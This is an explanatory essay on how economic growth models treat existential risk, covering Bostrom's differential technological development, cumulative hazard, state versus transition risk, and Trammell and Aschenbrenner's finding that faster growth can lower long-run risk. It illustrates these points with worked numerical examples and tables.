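# Economic growth and differential technological development: do growth models tell us which technologies to accelerate?

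## Differential technological development and how growth models treat technology

Differential technological development is the strategy of slowing technologies that threaten people and speeding up those that protect them, to change the order in which they arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002 in a survey of existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Growth theorists, the economists who study why output per person rises over decades, treat new technology as the main source of higher living standards. Since Bostrom's proposal, some of them have built models in which new technology can also end civilisation, and they use these models to work out whether faster progress makes long-run survival more or less likely. It is not obvious that the models bear on Bostrom's strategy, because the simplest ones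 do not distinguish dangerous technology from protective technology.

### Bostrom's proposal

Bostrom argued in 2002 that bans are a weak defence against dangerous technologies. Somebody will probably build any technology with large commercial potential, and for something like a self-replicating weapon, a single breach of the ban could be fatal. But governments and funders can affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He argued that they should therefore try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and disease sensors while delaying biological weapons. He considered developments neutral if they help attack and defence equally. He also favoured promoting superintelligence, because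 he thought people would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help with the other risks.

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), restated the principle and widened it to cover disasters well short of extinction, such as the death of 15% of the world's population. The growth models use the narrower, existential threshold.

If the tools for building a pandemic pathogen spread before anyone can make a vaccine quickly enough to stop one, the world is in danger until vaccine development catches up. Ideally, the vaccine comes first. If it doesn't, Bostrom wants the gap to be as short as possible, so that people can get through it with other countermeasures or luck. The argument holds even if every feasible invention will eventually be made, because only the timing has to change. It helps little where the means of protection remain much harder to build than the means of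 destruction.

Differential technological development also needs foresight. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, most of them white, with perhaps a black one that destroys the civilisation that draws it. If nobody can predict a ball's colour at all, nobody can choose to draw the white ones first. He therefore gives the balls textures that offer some clue to their colour, and ties some of them together with elastic bands, so that pulling out one drags others along. For example, vaccine research may also produce some of the knowledge needed to make pathogens.

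### Hazard rate, cumulative risk and survival

Comparing one order of arrival with another takes a measure of total danger. The building block is the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time, usually a year, that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk, X, and the probability of long-run survival is

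$$S_\infty = e^{-X}.$$

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year for 100 years and zero after that. Then the cumulative hazard X is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, and the probability of survival is $e^{-0.1}$, about 90%. When X is small, it nearly equals the probability of catastrophe. The gap widens as X grows, because a civilisation that has already ended runs no further risk, and X can exceed one even though a probability can't. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which models how fast AI companies should advance, converts a 75% chance of catastrophe into a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

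The 0.1% a year figure is closer to a convention than a measurement. Nicholas Stern used it in his 2007 review of the economics of climate change to justify giving distant generations slightly less weight. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) chose the parameters of their model in *Existential Risk and Growth* to reproduce roughly this rate for the present day.

The same arithmetic gives the value of changing the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pathogen tools arrive in year 20 and a fully effective vaccine in year 30, and that the hazard rate is 1% a year in between and zero otherwise. The ten-year gap makes X equal to 0.1. Delaying the tools by five years halves X, and bringing the vaccine forward by ten years reduces it to zero. Delaying the tools by one month raises the chance of survival by a little under 0.08 percentage points, which is small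 but still matters when everyone's life is at stake. Bostrom makes a similar point against the scientist who reasons that somebody else will make the discovery anyway. If the scientist's work had no effect on the date of discovery, it would be a waste of time and money.

The danger may continue indefinitely, though. If the hazard rate stays at any fixed level above zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. A falling hazard rate may not be enough to prevent this either. The table shows three paths that all start at 0.1% a year.

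| Path of the hazard rate | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | X over all time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 37% | 0.005% | practically zero | infinite |
| Falls in proportion to 1/(100 + t), with t in years | 79% | 63% | 40% | infinite |
| Falls by 1% a year | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.1 |

On the middle path, the hazard rate keeps falling and reaches a tenth of its starting value after 900 years. But each tenfold lengthening of the horizon adds about 0.23 to X, so X grows without limit. This path is the borderline case, because a hazard rate that falls like $1/t^{\kappa}$ gives a finite X only if κ is greater than one. So anyone who hopes for a very long future has to believe that the world will become safer fast enough to keep X finite.

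Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only human-caused catastrophes. A natural hazard rate that never fell would make X infinite on its own, but they cite an estimate that this rate is below one in 870,000 per year, which would add at most about 0.01 to X over ten thousand years.

### Technology as one number

In a growth model, technology is usually a single number, A, which measures how much an economy can produce from given people and equipment. In the version that Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate, the most that society can consume equals A, and A grows by 2% a year, doubling about every 35 years. The hazard rate depends on A because, at each level of A, the world has some ability to engineer pathogens and some ability to make vaccines against them. If the next increase in A adds more danger than protection, the hazard rate rises.

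Representing technology as a single number, A, does little harm in the study of living standards, but it leaves out the subject of Bostrom's proposal, which is the order in which technologies arrive. The model fixes that order in advance, so a policymaker can change only how fast the world moves through it. A also weights each idea by how much it adds to output, which doesn't measure the idea's effect on the hazard rate. A cheaper way to synthesise DNA may add a good deal to output, while a vaccine held in reserve for a pandemic that never comes adds almost nothing.

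Some models let A grow at a given rate. Others derive its growth from an idea production function, whose usual form goes back to the economist Charles Jones's work in the 1990s:

$$\text{new ideas per year} = \text{constant} \times L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}.$$

L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) captures how much extra researchers get in each other's way. If λ is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas; if it is one half, doubling the flow takes four times as many researchers. The exponent φ (phi) captures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if old ideas help researchers find new ones, and negative if new ideas are harder to find because the easy ones have already been found. Gan gives AI research an equation of similar shape, with computing power in place of researchers. The exponent on computing power is one half, and for the same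 computing power, research runs ten times as fast at the top of the model's capability range as at the bottom.

When φ is below one, steady growth needs an ever larger research force. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the growth rate of A settles at λn/(1 − φ), which is 2% a year when n is 1% a year, λ is one and φ is one half. If the number of researchers stops growing, A keeps rising but by a smaller percentage every year. This matters for survival because protection also comes from research. Aschenbrenner (2019) concluded in an earlier paper of the same title, *Existential Risk and Growth*, that catastrophe may be unavoidable in the long run if the returns to research diminish quickly and the hazard rate climbs steeply as the economy grows.

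### The planner, the discount rate and gamma

Spending on safety leaves less for consumption, so a model needs a decision-maker to choose how much to spend on each. Economists use a planner, an imagined decision-maker who divides all of society's resources between consumption and safety to maximize expected welfare. They use the planner's choice to represent what a well-governed society would choose, given its preferences.

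The discount rate measures how much less the planner values welfare for each year it is delayed. At 2% a year, the value in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, welfare 50 years from now counts 37% as much as welfare today, and welfare 200 years from now about 2% as much. The probability of survival is not discounted this way, so a catastrophe in the year 5000 lowers it as much as an equally likely one next year. The planner in these models therefore does not maximise survival. The modellers assume a somewhat impatient planner and then calculate how its choices affect X.

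Gamma (γ), the curvature of utility, describes how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. With γ at one, a doubling of consumption halves the value of the next dollar. With γ at 1.5, it cuts that value to 35%. The formula for the welfare that a level of consumption C provides is

$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\gamma} - 1}{1-\gamma},$$

where C = 1 marks the level at which life is no better than death (at γ = 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of C). When γ is above one, welfare has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can break. At 1.5 the ceiling is 2. People who consume four times the bare minimum are already halfway there, and at a hundred times the minimum they have reached 1.8. From that point unlimited riches could add only 0.2, while extinction would take away 1.8. At γ of one or less there is no ceiling, and a sufficiently large gain in consumption can justify a good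 deal of danger.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who chooses whether to accept an AI that raises growth but also carries a risk of extinction, which increases as consumption rises. If γ is above one, the planner tolerates very little risk, however large the boost to growth. If γ is one or below, the planner tolerates much more risk, and the tolerance increases with the boost. In that case, a higher discount rate has opposing effects, because an impatient planner cares less about both later extinction and later riches.

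### Overall speed, relative speed and steerability

People who argue about speeding up or slowing down technology may disagree about three separate things. The first is overall speed, meaning whether all technologies should come sooner or later with their order unchanged. The second is relative speed, meaning which technologies should advance faster than others. The third is steerability, meaning whether anyone can change the direction of research at all.

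The introductory essay *Differential technological development* quotes a thought experiment by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. If the world of 1800 were magically replaced with the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would be much more pleasant to live in, but in the long run all the same things would happen a hundred years earlier. Christiano concludes that general progress matters far less to the distant future than differential progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply, in effect, that a world that jumps ahead also skips the dangers of the years it jumps over. Who is right depends on whether danger builds up with time spent at a level of technology or comes from discovery itself. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive and may well be high.

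Even a firm conclusion that faster technology is better would not settle which technologies to accelerate, because "faster technology" can mean speeding up all research or only some of it. In the earlier example, the pathogen tools arrive in year 20 and the vaccine in year 30. If all research runs twice as fast, they arrive in years 10 and 15, the gap shrinks to five years, and X falls from 0.1 to 0.05. If only the pathogen tools come ten years sooner, the gap grows to twenty years and X doubles to 0.2.

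Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme example. Let the hazard rate be A times x, where x shrinks as $(1+t)^{-2}$ because safety measures improve independently of A. If A grows as $(1+t)^{1/2}$, the cumulative hazard X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. Doubling the speed of both A and x cuts X to 1 and raises the chance of survival to 37%. But if x follows its original path and only A speeds up, to $(1+t)^{3/2}$, X becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero. They write that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall speed of research.

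The overall speed of scientific progress can, however, shift the balance between attack and defence. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares large organisations, which work at the frontier of science and supply the defences, with small ones that lag some years behind and pose the danger. The faster science advances, the further behind the small groups are. With a ten-year lag, growth of 2% a year puts the frontier 22% ahead of them, and growth of 4% puts it 48% ahead. This advantage depends on the lag and would vanish if small groups could use every new capability at once. A better ratio of defence to offence also does not necessarily mean a lower hazard rate, since both sides become more capable.

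Sceptics of differential technological development usually start by doubting that technology can be steered. They argue that if a technology is feasible, somebody will develop it, so cutting its funding is futile. In a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that *Differential technological development* reproduces, Bostrom pointed out that hardly anyone makes this objection when a government proposes to increase research funding, though the logic is the same. He again answers that dates and circumstances matter even if completion is inevitable. This shows that changing the order would be worthwhile, but not that it can be done. Pathogen engineering and vaccine design both draw on cheap gene sequencing and synthesis, so a funder who is certain that the vaccine should come first may find that every grant for it also brings the pathogen closer. A ministry could also have complete control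 over its research budget but be unable to tell which projects would lower the hazard rate.

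## What happens to total risk when all technology speeds up

Suppose a government can change only how fast technology arrives. A neutral acceleration brings all technologies forward, including both vaccines and pathogen tools, without changing their order. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that in the simplest model this does not make an existential catastrophe more likely, even if a more capable civilisation has more ways to destroy itself. Their argument takes one step of calculus and rests on the assumption that the danger in any year depends only on the technology that exists in that year.

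### Adding up risk by technology level

Let δ(A) be the hazard rate when technology stands at level A. It may rise and fall with A in any pattern, provided it always stays above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that A keeps rising and has no upper limit. The world therefore passes through every level exactly once, and cumulative risk, X, comes out the same whether one adds up the hazard rate year by year or level by level:

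$$X=\int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA.$$

Here $\dot A$ is the speed of technological progress, in units of A per year, when the world reaches level A. Its inverse is the time the world spends on each unit, so the right-hand side multiplies the danger at each level by the time spent there. Because speed appears only in the denominator, faster progress through any range of levels lowers the risk from that range without changing the risk from any other.

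Suppose we measure technology in years of progress at today's speed. In this invented example, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year for the next 50 units of technology, 0.3% a year for the 100 units after that, and practically zero from then on. At today's speed, the cumulative hazard X is 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, and the chance of survival is 70%. At twice the speed, the world spends 25 years in the first stretch and 50 in the second, so X falls to 0.175 and the chance of survival rises to 84%.

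A sudden jump forward is the extreme case, because the world spends no time at the levels it skips. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate the effect of a ten-year jump today, assuming the hazard rate is now 0.1% a year and rising by 2% a year. The skipped decade would have added about 0.011 to X, so skipping it raises the chance of survival, which is 65% in their simulation, by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small for a ten-year jump because the starting hazard rate is low.

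Acceleration can increase cumulative risk in the short run. In the invented example, the faster world enters the dangerous stretch in year 25 instead of year 50. By year 50 its cumulative risk is 0.1, twice the slower world's 0.05, and the slower world's cumulative risk does not exceed it until about year 92. A commenter in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* noticed that in a graph from Aschenbrenner's earlier paper, the accelerated path seemed to carry more extinction risk over the next 100 years, and that people who worry about AI usually think in terms of 20 to 100 years. In slides for a talk in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. Their long-run result applies to someone who cares as much about a catastrophe in 150 years as about one in 30.

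Technology also has to stay ahead of its old schedule after the speed-up. If research runs faster and then slower until technology is back on that schedule, X could rise or fall, because the world has spent less time at the earlier levels of technology and more at the later ones. In the example, if a research boom shortens the 0.1% stretch and a slump then lengthens the 0.3% stretch, each year shifted from the first to the second adds 0.002 to X.

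### Finite and infinite cumulative risk

X is finite because the invented example ends in safety. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and it stays certain after a temporary acceleration, which removes only a finite amount from X. Acceleration therefore makes survival more likely if survival is possible and has no effect on its chances otherwise, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not need to know which case the real world is in. They credit Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2024 work by the philosopher Toby Ord with making the point about speed informally before them.

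A permanent acceleration can sometimes make an infinite X finite. On the earlier path, the hazard rate starts at 0.1% and falls in proportion to 1/(100 + t). This would happen if technology were A = 100 + t and the hazard rate were 0.1/A. If technology instead followed $(100+t)^2/100$, it would start from the same level but grow twice as fast at first, and its speed would keep increasing. The hazard rate would then be $10/(100+t)^2$, X would be 0.1, and the chance of survival would rise from zero to about 90%. Permanently doubling the original speed would not be enough, because half of an infinite X is still infinite.

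Even if acceleration doesn't make an eventual catastrophe more likely when X is infinite, it may well bring the catastrophe sooner. A civilisation with a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year lasts 1,000 years on average, and one with a rate of 1% lasts 100. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten the life expectancy of a civilisation that is bound to end. A pessimist who expects technology to stay dangerous for ever therefore has a reason to slow it down, since the catastrophe can only be delayed.

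The case for speed therefore depends on having some hope of eventual safety, and the technology-only model gives no grounds for that hope. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if progress has so far raised the hazard rate, their advice amounts to speeding up on the "blind hope" that the trend reverses. They look for better grounds by modelling a planner who buys more safety as society grows richer, partly because the philosopher David Thorstad has complained that writers mostly assert, with little defence, that a safe era is coming.

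If technology stagnates, so that A stops rising, the hazard rate stays where it is and catastrophe is eventually certain, even if the next few levels of technology would have brought safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate was perhaps much lower then, but the survivors would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again, and with enough repetitions, one would presumably end in catastrophe. Aschenbrenner summarised the lesson of his earlier paper in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* as "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". The technology-only model supports the claim that stagnation is risky, but it has to assume that growth leads to safety.

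Even the claim about stagnation depends on what counts as technology. A world that invented nothing after today could still dismantle its nuclear weapons, agree on inspections, or learn to run its existing laboratories more carefully. If such measures kept reducing the hazard rate quickly enough, X would be finite without any new technology. The model excludes this possibility because its hazard rate changes only when A does. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, which argues against the idea that freezing technology would also freeze society, is more cautious than Aschenbrenner. It describes a choice between risks and treats it as debatable whether accelerating, developing technologies differentially or stopping is safest.

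### Risk from discovery itself

The danger discussed so far is state risk, which comes from living with technologies that already exist and builds up with time. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which traces the idea to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, gives the example of asteroids. A strike is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because the exposure lasts a year longer. Transition risk, or step risk, comes from discovering or introducing something new. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention experiments in a frontier virology laboratory and building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. If everyone stopped introducing new things, this risk would disappear at once.

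Some inventions bring both a one-time risk and a continuing one. Any danger from the first nuclear test was over within a day, while the danger from nuclear arsenals has been building up ever since. The stage at which an invention becomes dangerous can also matter. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a forum post on Aschenbrenner's earlier model, points out that ideas in academic papers do no direct damage, and that a civilisation might know how to make nuclear weapons but never build any. On that view, the steps to count are the technologies people put into use.

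Charles Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model is a model of pure transition risk. Each new discovery carries a chance of catastrophe that does not depend on how soon the next one follows. If that chance is one in a thousand and there are a hundred discoveries to come, the chance of surviving them all is $0.999^{100}$, about 90%, whether they take a century or a decade. Bostrom's urn works the same way if the balls are drawn at random, because drawing faster does not add any black ones. Under these assumptions, Christiano is right that faster general progress makes the same things happen earlier, including any catastrophe that ends civilisation and the benefits of every safe discovery before it.

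Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat Russian roulette as one point on a scale. Let v be the speed of technology, and let the hazard rate be proportional to $v^{\zeta}$, where the exponent ζ (zeta) describes how danger grows when discoveries crowd together. Crossing a range of D units of technology takes D/v years, so the cumulative risk from that range is

$$X = c\,v^{\zeta}\times\frac{D}{v} = c\,D\,v^{\zeta-1},$$

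where c is a constant. At ζ = 0, speed has no effect on the yearly hazard and the formula describes pure state risk. At ζ = 1 it describes Russian roulette. The table shows what happens when the speed doubles over a range that would otherwise contribute 0.2 to X. Without the doubling, the chance of crossing that range safely is 82%.

| ζ | Yearly hazard when speed doubles | X when speed doubles | Chance of crossing safely |
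|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | 0.14 | 87% |
| 1 | × 2 | 0.20 | 82% |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | 0.28 | 75% |
| 2 | × 4 | 0.40 | 67% |

A ζ above one means that running two experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after the other. That could happen if new technologies interact in unforeseen ways, or if regulators and doctors can handle only so many surprises at once. A ζ below one means that simultaneous experiments are safer, perhaps because they share the same inspectors and alarms. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave the value of ζ open, so they also leave open whether faster progress raises or lowers transition risk.

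The danger of each discovery can also change as technology advances. If technology has grown by a roughly constant percentage for a long time, its growth rate cannot explain a rise in the hazard rate. If the hazard rate has risen and all of it is transition risk, each percentage step must have become more dangerous than the last. This makes the sequence of discoveries more worrying, but it is not a reason to go through it faster or slower.

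Safety policy can move the dividing line at ζ = 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a planner who is already giving up some consumption for safety and who gives up more when faster discovery raises the danger. In their model, a brief acceleration then lowers cumulative risk as long as

$$\zeta < 1 + \frac{\beta}{\gamma - 1},$$

where γ is the curvature of utility and β measures how steeply the hazard falls as the planner cuts consumption for the sake of safety. With γ at 1.5 and β at 2, the threshold moves from one to five. The result leans on an assumption that one safety measure covers every experiment under way. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens fits this assumption fairly well, because the same monitoring works for ten laboratories as for one. Protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their model is "in no sense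 a thorough study" of growth and transition risk.

### The speed with the lowest cumulative risk

In practice both kinds of risk probably exist, and they can pull in opposite directions. Suppose the hazard rate is $s + kv^2$. The constant s is state risk, which is there at any speed, and the other term is transition risk with ζ = 2. Dividing by v turns risk per year into risk per unit of progress:

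$$\frac{s}{v} + kv.$$

Going faster reduces state risk and increases transition risk. Their sum is lowest at $v=\sqrt{s/k}$, where the two are equal. If today's speed is v = 1, and s = 0.001 and k = 0.00025 (again, invented values), total risk is lowest at twice today's speed. The table gives the cumulative risk from the next hundred units of progress.

| Speed | Years taken | State part of X | Transition part of X | X | Chance of crossing safely |
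|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.003 | 1.003 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.213 | 81% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 88% |
| 2 | 50 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 90% |
| 4 | 25 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 88% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.260 | 77% |

Going at half or twice the best speed lowers the chance of crossing safely by only about two percentage points here, while going at a tenth of today's speed is far worse than any other option in the table. But the best speed depends heavily on k. If k is 0.004 instead, the best speed is half of today's, and slowing down to it raises the chance of crossing safely from 61% to 67%.

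Russian roulette risk does not affect the best speed. Suppose we add a further hazard of 0.01v per year, which is 0.01 per unit of progress at any speed. The best speed is still twice today's, even though X over the hundred units rises to 1.1 and the chance of crossing safely falls to 33%. Most of the danger can therefore come from the discoveries themselves without giving any reason to change the speed.

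Trammell and Aschenbrenner made this kind of trade-off central to the December 2025 version of their paper. In the 2024 version, they asked whether an acceleration raises or lowers cumulative risk, and concluded that concern for long-term survival should typically favour speed. In the 2025 version, they ask which growth rate minimises that risk. Below that rate, they write, faster technology both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk, so there is no trade-off, but above it, getting richer faster means accepting more risk. They contrast this with earlier studies that assume stagnation is safe, which is true only if existing technologies pose no risk.

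For a finite speed to be best, the hazard rate must be strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that each extra experiment in a given year adds more danger than the one before. In the formula above, this means ζ is greater than one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster growth then raises transition risk and that the risk-minimising rate may be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive" (2025 version, in a passage reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy*, a business newsletter, 2026). This is because s/v, in the first row of the table, grows without limit as v approaches zero, however small s is.

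A positive risk-minimising speed rules out slowing to a crawl, but the world could now be either below or above that speed. 2PM therefore goes too far when it treats the result as a refutation of nearly every argument for slowing down and tells executives that speed is the only instrument that reduces exposure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the risk-minimising rate "may easily be high", which describes what their model allows. To tell whether speeding up would now reduce risk, one would need to know how much of today's hazard rate would remain if discovery stopped, and how sharply the rest rises when discoveries come faster.

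### Stopping and slowing down

A world that slows technological development still reaches every level of technology eventually, but a world that stops avoids all the transition risk beyond the stopping point. Similarly, waiting longer between shots in Russian roulette doesn't make a player safer, but quitting removes the remaining danger. This is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner can find both that faster growth sometimes lowers transition risk and that complete stagnation would be safest if there were no state risk. In Jones's models too, there can be a level of technology at which a planner should stop, even though the speed of getting there makes no difference to the risk.

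In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, one participant objects that the world may be at low risk today, and that further growth may mean "climbing the risk mountain" before reaching safety on the other side. If the mountain is high enough, climbing it faster helps little. Suppose the present state risk is 0.01% a year, and the next 300 units of progress each carry a Russian roulette risk of 0.01, after which the world is safe. X is then about 3.03 at today's speed and 3.015 at twice that speed, so the chance of reaching safety is about 5% either way. If the world stops where it is, it has a 90% chance of lasting another 1,000 years and a 37% chance of lasting 10,000, but no chance of lasting for ever.

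In this example, a halt would therefore remove most of the risk for many centuries, while doubling or halving the speed would hardly change it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would have to reply that a 5% chance of an unlimited future is worth more than a very good chance of a long but limited one. Some people concerned with the distant future would accept that, but someone who cares mainly about the next thirty generations would not. A growth model can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how to value the future. People could also restart development after a halt, once they had found a safer route, and that would change the comparison.

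Under pure state risk, a temporary pause adds the present hazard rate to X for each year it lasts. Under Russian roulette, it has no effect on X, because the world takes the same risks afterwards. In both cases, a pause helps only if something other than technology improves during it.

### When safety does not speed up too

Everything in the technology-only argument depends on the acceleration being balanced. When technology moves twice as fast, everything else that determines the hazard rate has to move twice as fast as well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state this limit themselves and show how much it matters with the example introduced earlier, in which the hazard rate is A multiplied by a safety factor $(1+t)^{-2}$ that depends only on calendar time. If technology grows as $A=(1+t)^k$, the hazard rate is $(1+t)^{k-2}$, and for k below one its total over all time is

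$$X=\int_0^\infty (1+t)^{k-2}\,dt=\frac{1}{1-k}.$$

| k | X | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0 |

The chance of survival in the table is highest at k = 0, where technology does not grow at all, although zero growth would make catastrophe certain in the technology-only model. Survival becomes less likely as k increases. At k = 0.9, almost no world survives, even though the hazard rate still falls over time and people would see the world becoming safer every year. Once k reaches one, technology adds danger so quickly that improvements in safety can't keep total risk finite.

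A safety factor independent of technology and one that keeps perfect pace with it are both extreme assumptions. There are reasons to expect safety to depend partly on the passage of time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, a theoretical study of how to regulate a risky technology, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) note that some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed, however widely people use the technology. Legal rules and economic policies also take time to put in place. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their model can include efforts to make a harmful technology safe, where reaching a large scale does not raise the chance of success in any period and may lower it. Waiting then has a value that a hazard rate depending only on A leaves out.

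The same limit applies when people use the result for a single technology. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay on the 2024 version, argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to AI risk. It ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. Taking the steps faster does reduce exposure if each step includes its share of the safety work. If developers speed up AI while the safety work takes as long as before, the situation is closer to the table above, and the result for neutral acceleration does not cover it.

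The result also does not settle whether to slow a single technology. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed that the United States and China cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research. According to Semafor's *View*, the pause would last a couple of years to give the industry time to build safeguards, while existing AI kept spreading through the economy. Such a pause is neither a neutral slowdown nor permanent stagnation. Even if it delayed all technological progress by two years, the extra exposure at a state risk of 0.1% a year would add only 0.002 to X. The remaining cumulative risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation is about 0.43, so on those numbers the safeguards would have to cut later risk by about half a percent to offset the added risk.

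## Whether richer societies buy more safety

The case for speed depends on society eventually becoming safe, and the wealth argument gives a reason to expect that it will. As people grow richer, they value an extra dollar of consumption less and their lives more, because their lives contain more to enjoy. A planner who weighs the two therefore gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. If that share grows quickly enough, the hazard rate peaks and then falls, and faster growth makes it fall sooner. The argument works only if safety is affordable and governments buy it.

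### The value of life relative to consumption

Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare their model with the economist Nancy Stokey's 1998 model of pollution. In Stokey's model, a poor society pollutes freely because it badly needs the output. Past a certain income, it starts giving up some output for a cleaner environment, and pollution falls while the economy keeps growing. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that inequality follows the same path as countries develop.

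Hall and Jones (2007) used similar reasoning to explain why health takes a rising share of spending. Someone with two cars gains little from a third, but an extra year of life gives them another year to enjoy everything else. Hall and Jones projected that the optimal share of spending on health would probably pass 30% by the middle of this century.

The key quantity is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. To find it, divide the welfare that a year provides by the welfare from an extra dollar, which turns it into dollars, and then divide by consumption. With the utility function introduced earlier, this gives

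$$\frac{u(C)}{C\,u'(C)}=\frac{C^{\gamma-1}-1}{\gamma-1},$$

or the logarithm of C when γ is one. C is again a multiple of the consumption level at which life is no better than death.

| C | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4 | 8 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 18 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 198 | 9,999 |

A year of life is never worth more than two years' consumption if γ is one half, however rich people become, but its value in years' consumption rises without limit if γ is one or more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a γ of 1.5 and set current consumption, C, at about nine, which makes a year of life worth four years' consumption. They cite an estimate of about five years' consumption for the United States in 2019.

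Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, a paper published in final form in 2016, showed how much can depend on this. In his Russian roulette model, each generation chooses whether to do research. Research raises consumption by a fraction g, but with probability π it kills everyone in that generation. Research is worth the risk, approximately, as long as

$$g > \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{u(C)}{C\,u'(C)}.$$

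Suppose research offers a 2% gain in consumption and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. It is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than about 20 years' consumption. If γ is 0.5, this always holds, so research never stops. If γ is 1, people stop research once they consume several hundred million times the bare minimum, and if γ is 1.5, they stop at about 120 times the minimum. Each generation in Jones's model cares only about itself, so the result does not depend on concern for descendants.

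### A planner who can pay for safety

Jones's generations can only continue or stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the planner keep the technology and pay to make it safer. Society consumes a fraction x of what it could consume:

$$C = Ax, \qquad \delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}.$$

The remainder, 1 − x, goes to safety. It includes spending on services such as pandemic detection and the consumption people lose when a government bans a risky production process. The exponent α determines how steeply the hazard rate δ rises with technology A if x stays the same, β determines how steeply it falls when the planner cuts x, and the constant $\bar\delta$ sets the overall level of danger. In the paper's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling A doubles the hazard rate, and cutting x by 10% lowers it by 19%.

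Every advance in technology is dangerous in this model unless the planner responds. But replacing x with C/A gives $\delta=\bar\delta A^{\alpha-\beta}C^{\beta}$. If β is greater than α, a society that holds its consumption fixed and puts all further gains into safety becomes steadily safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α. If it isn't, they write, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, which would itself destroy civilisation.

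Let v be the value of the future to the planner, meaning the expected, discounted welfare of everyone from now on if there has been no catastrophe so far. Each cut in x costs some welfare today and improves the chance of enjoying v. A planner who is paying for safety cuts x until

$$C^{1-\gamma}=\beta\,\delta\,v.$$

The left side is the gain from a small percentage increase in consumption, and the right side is the expected loss from the extra hazard that comes with it.

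At low levels of technology, the left side is larger even at x = 1, so the planner consumes everything and the hazard rate rises with A. Once A is high enough for the two sides to be equal, the planner starts reducing x, and in the long run the hazard rate falls if γ is above one. This rise and later fall in the hazard rate is the existential risk Kuznets curve.

Rearranging the condition shows why survival depends on γ:

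$$\delta=\frac{C^{1-\gamma}}{\beta v}.$$

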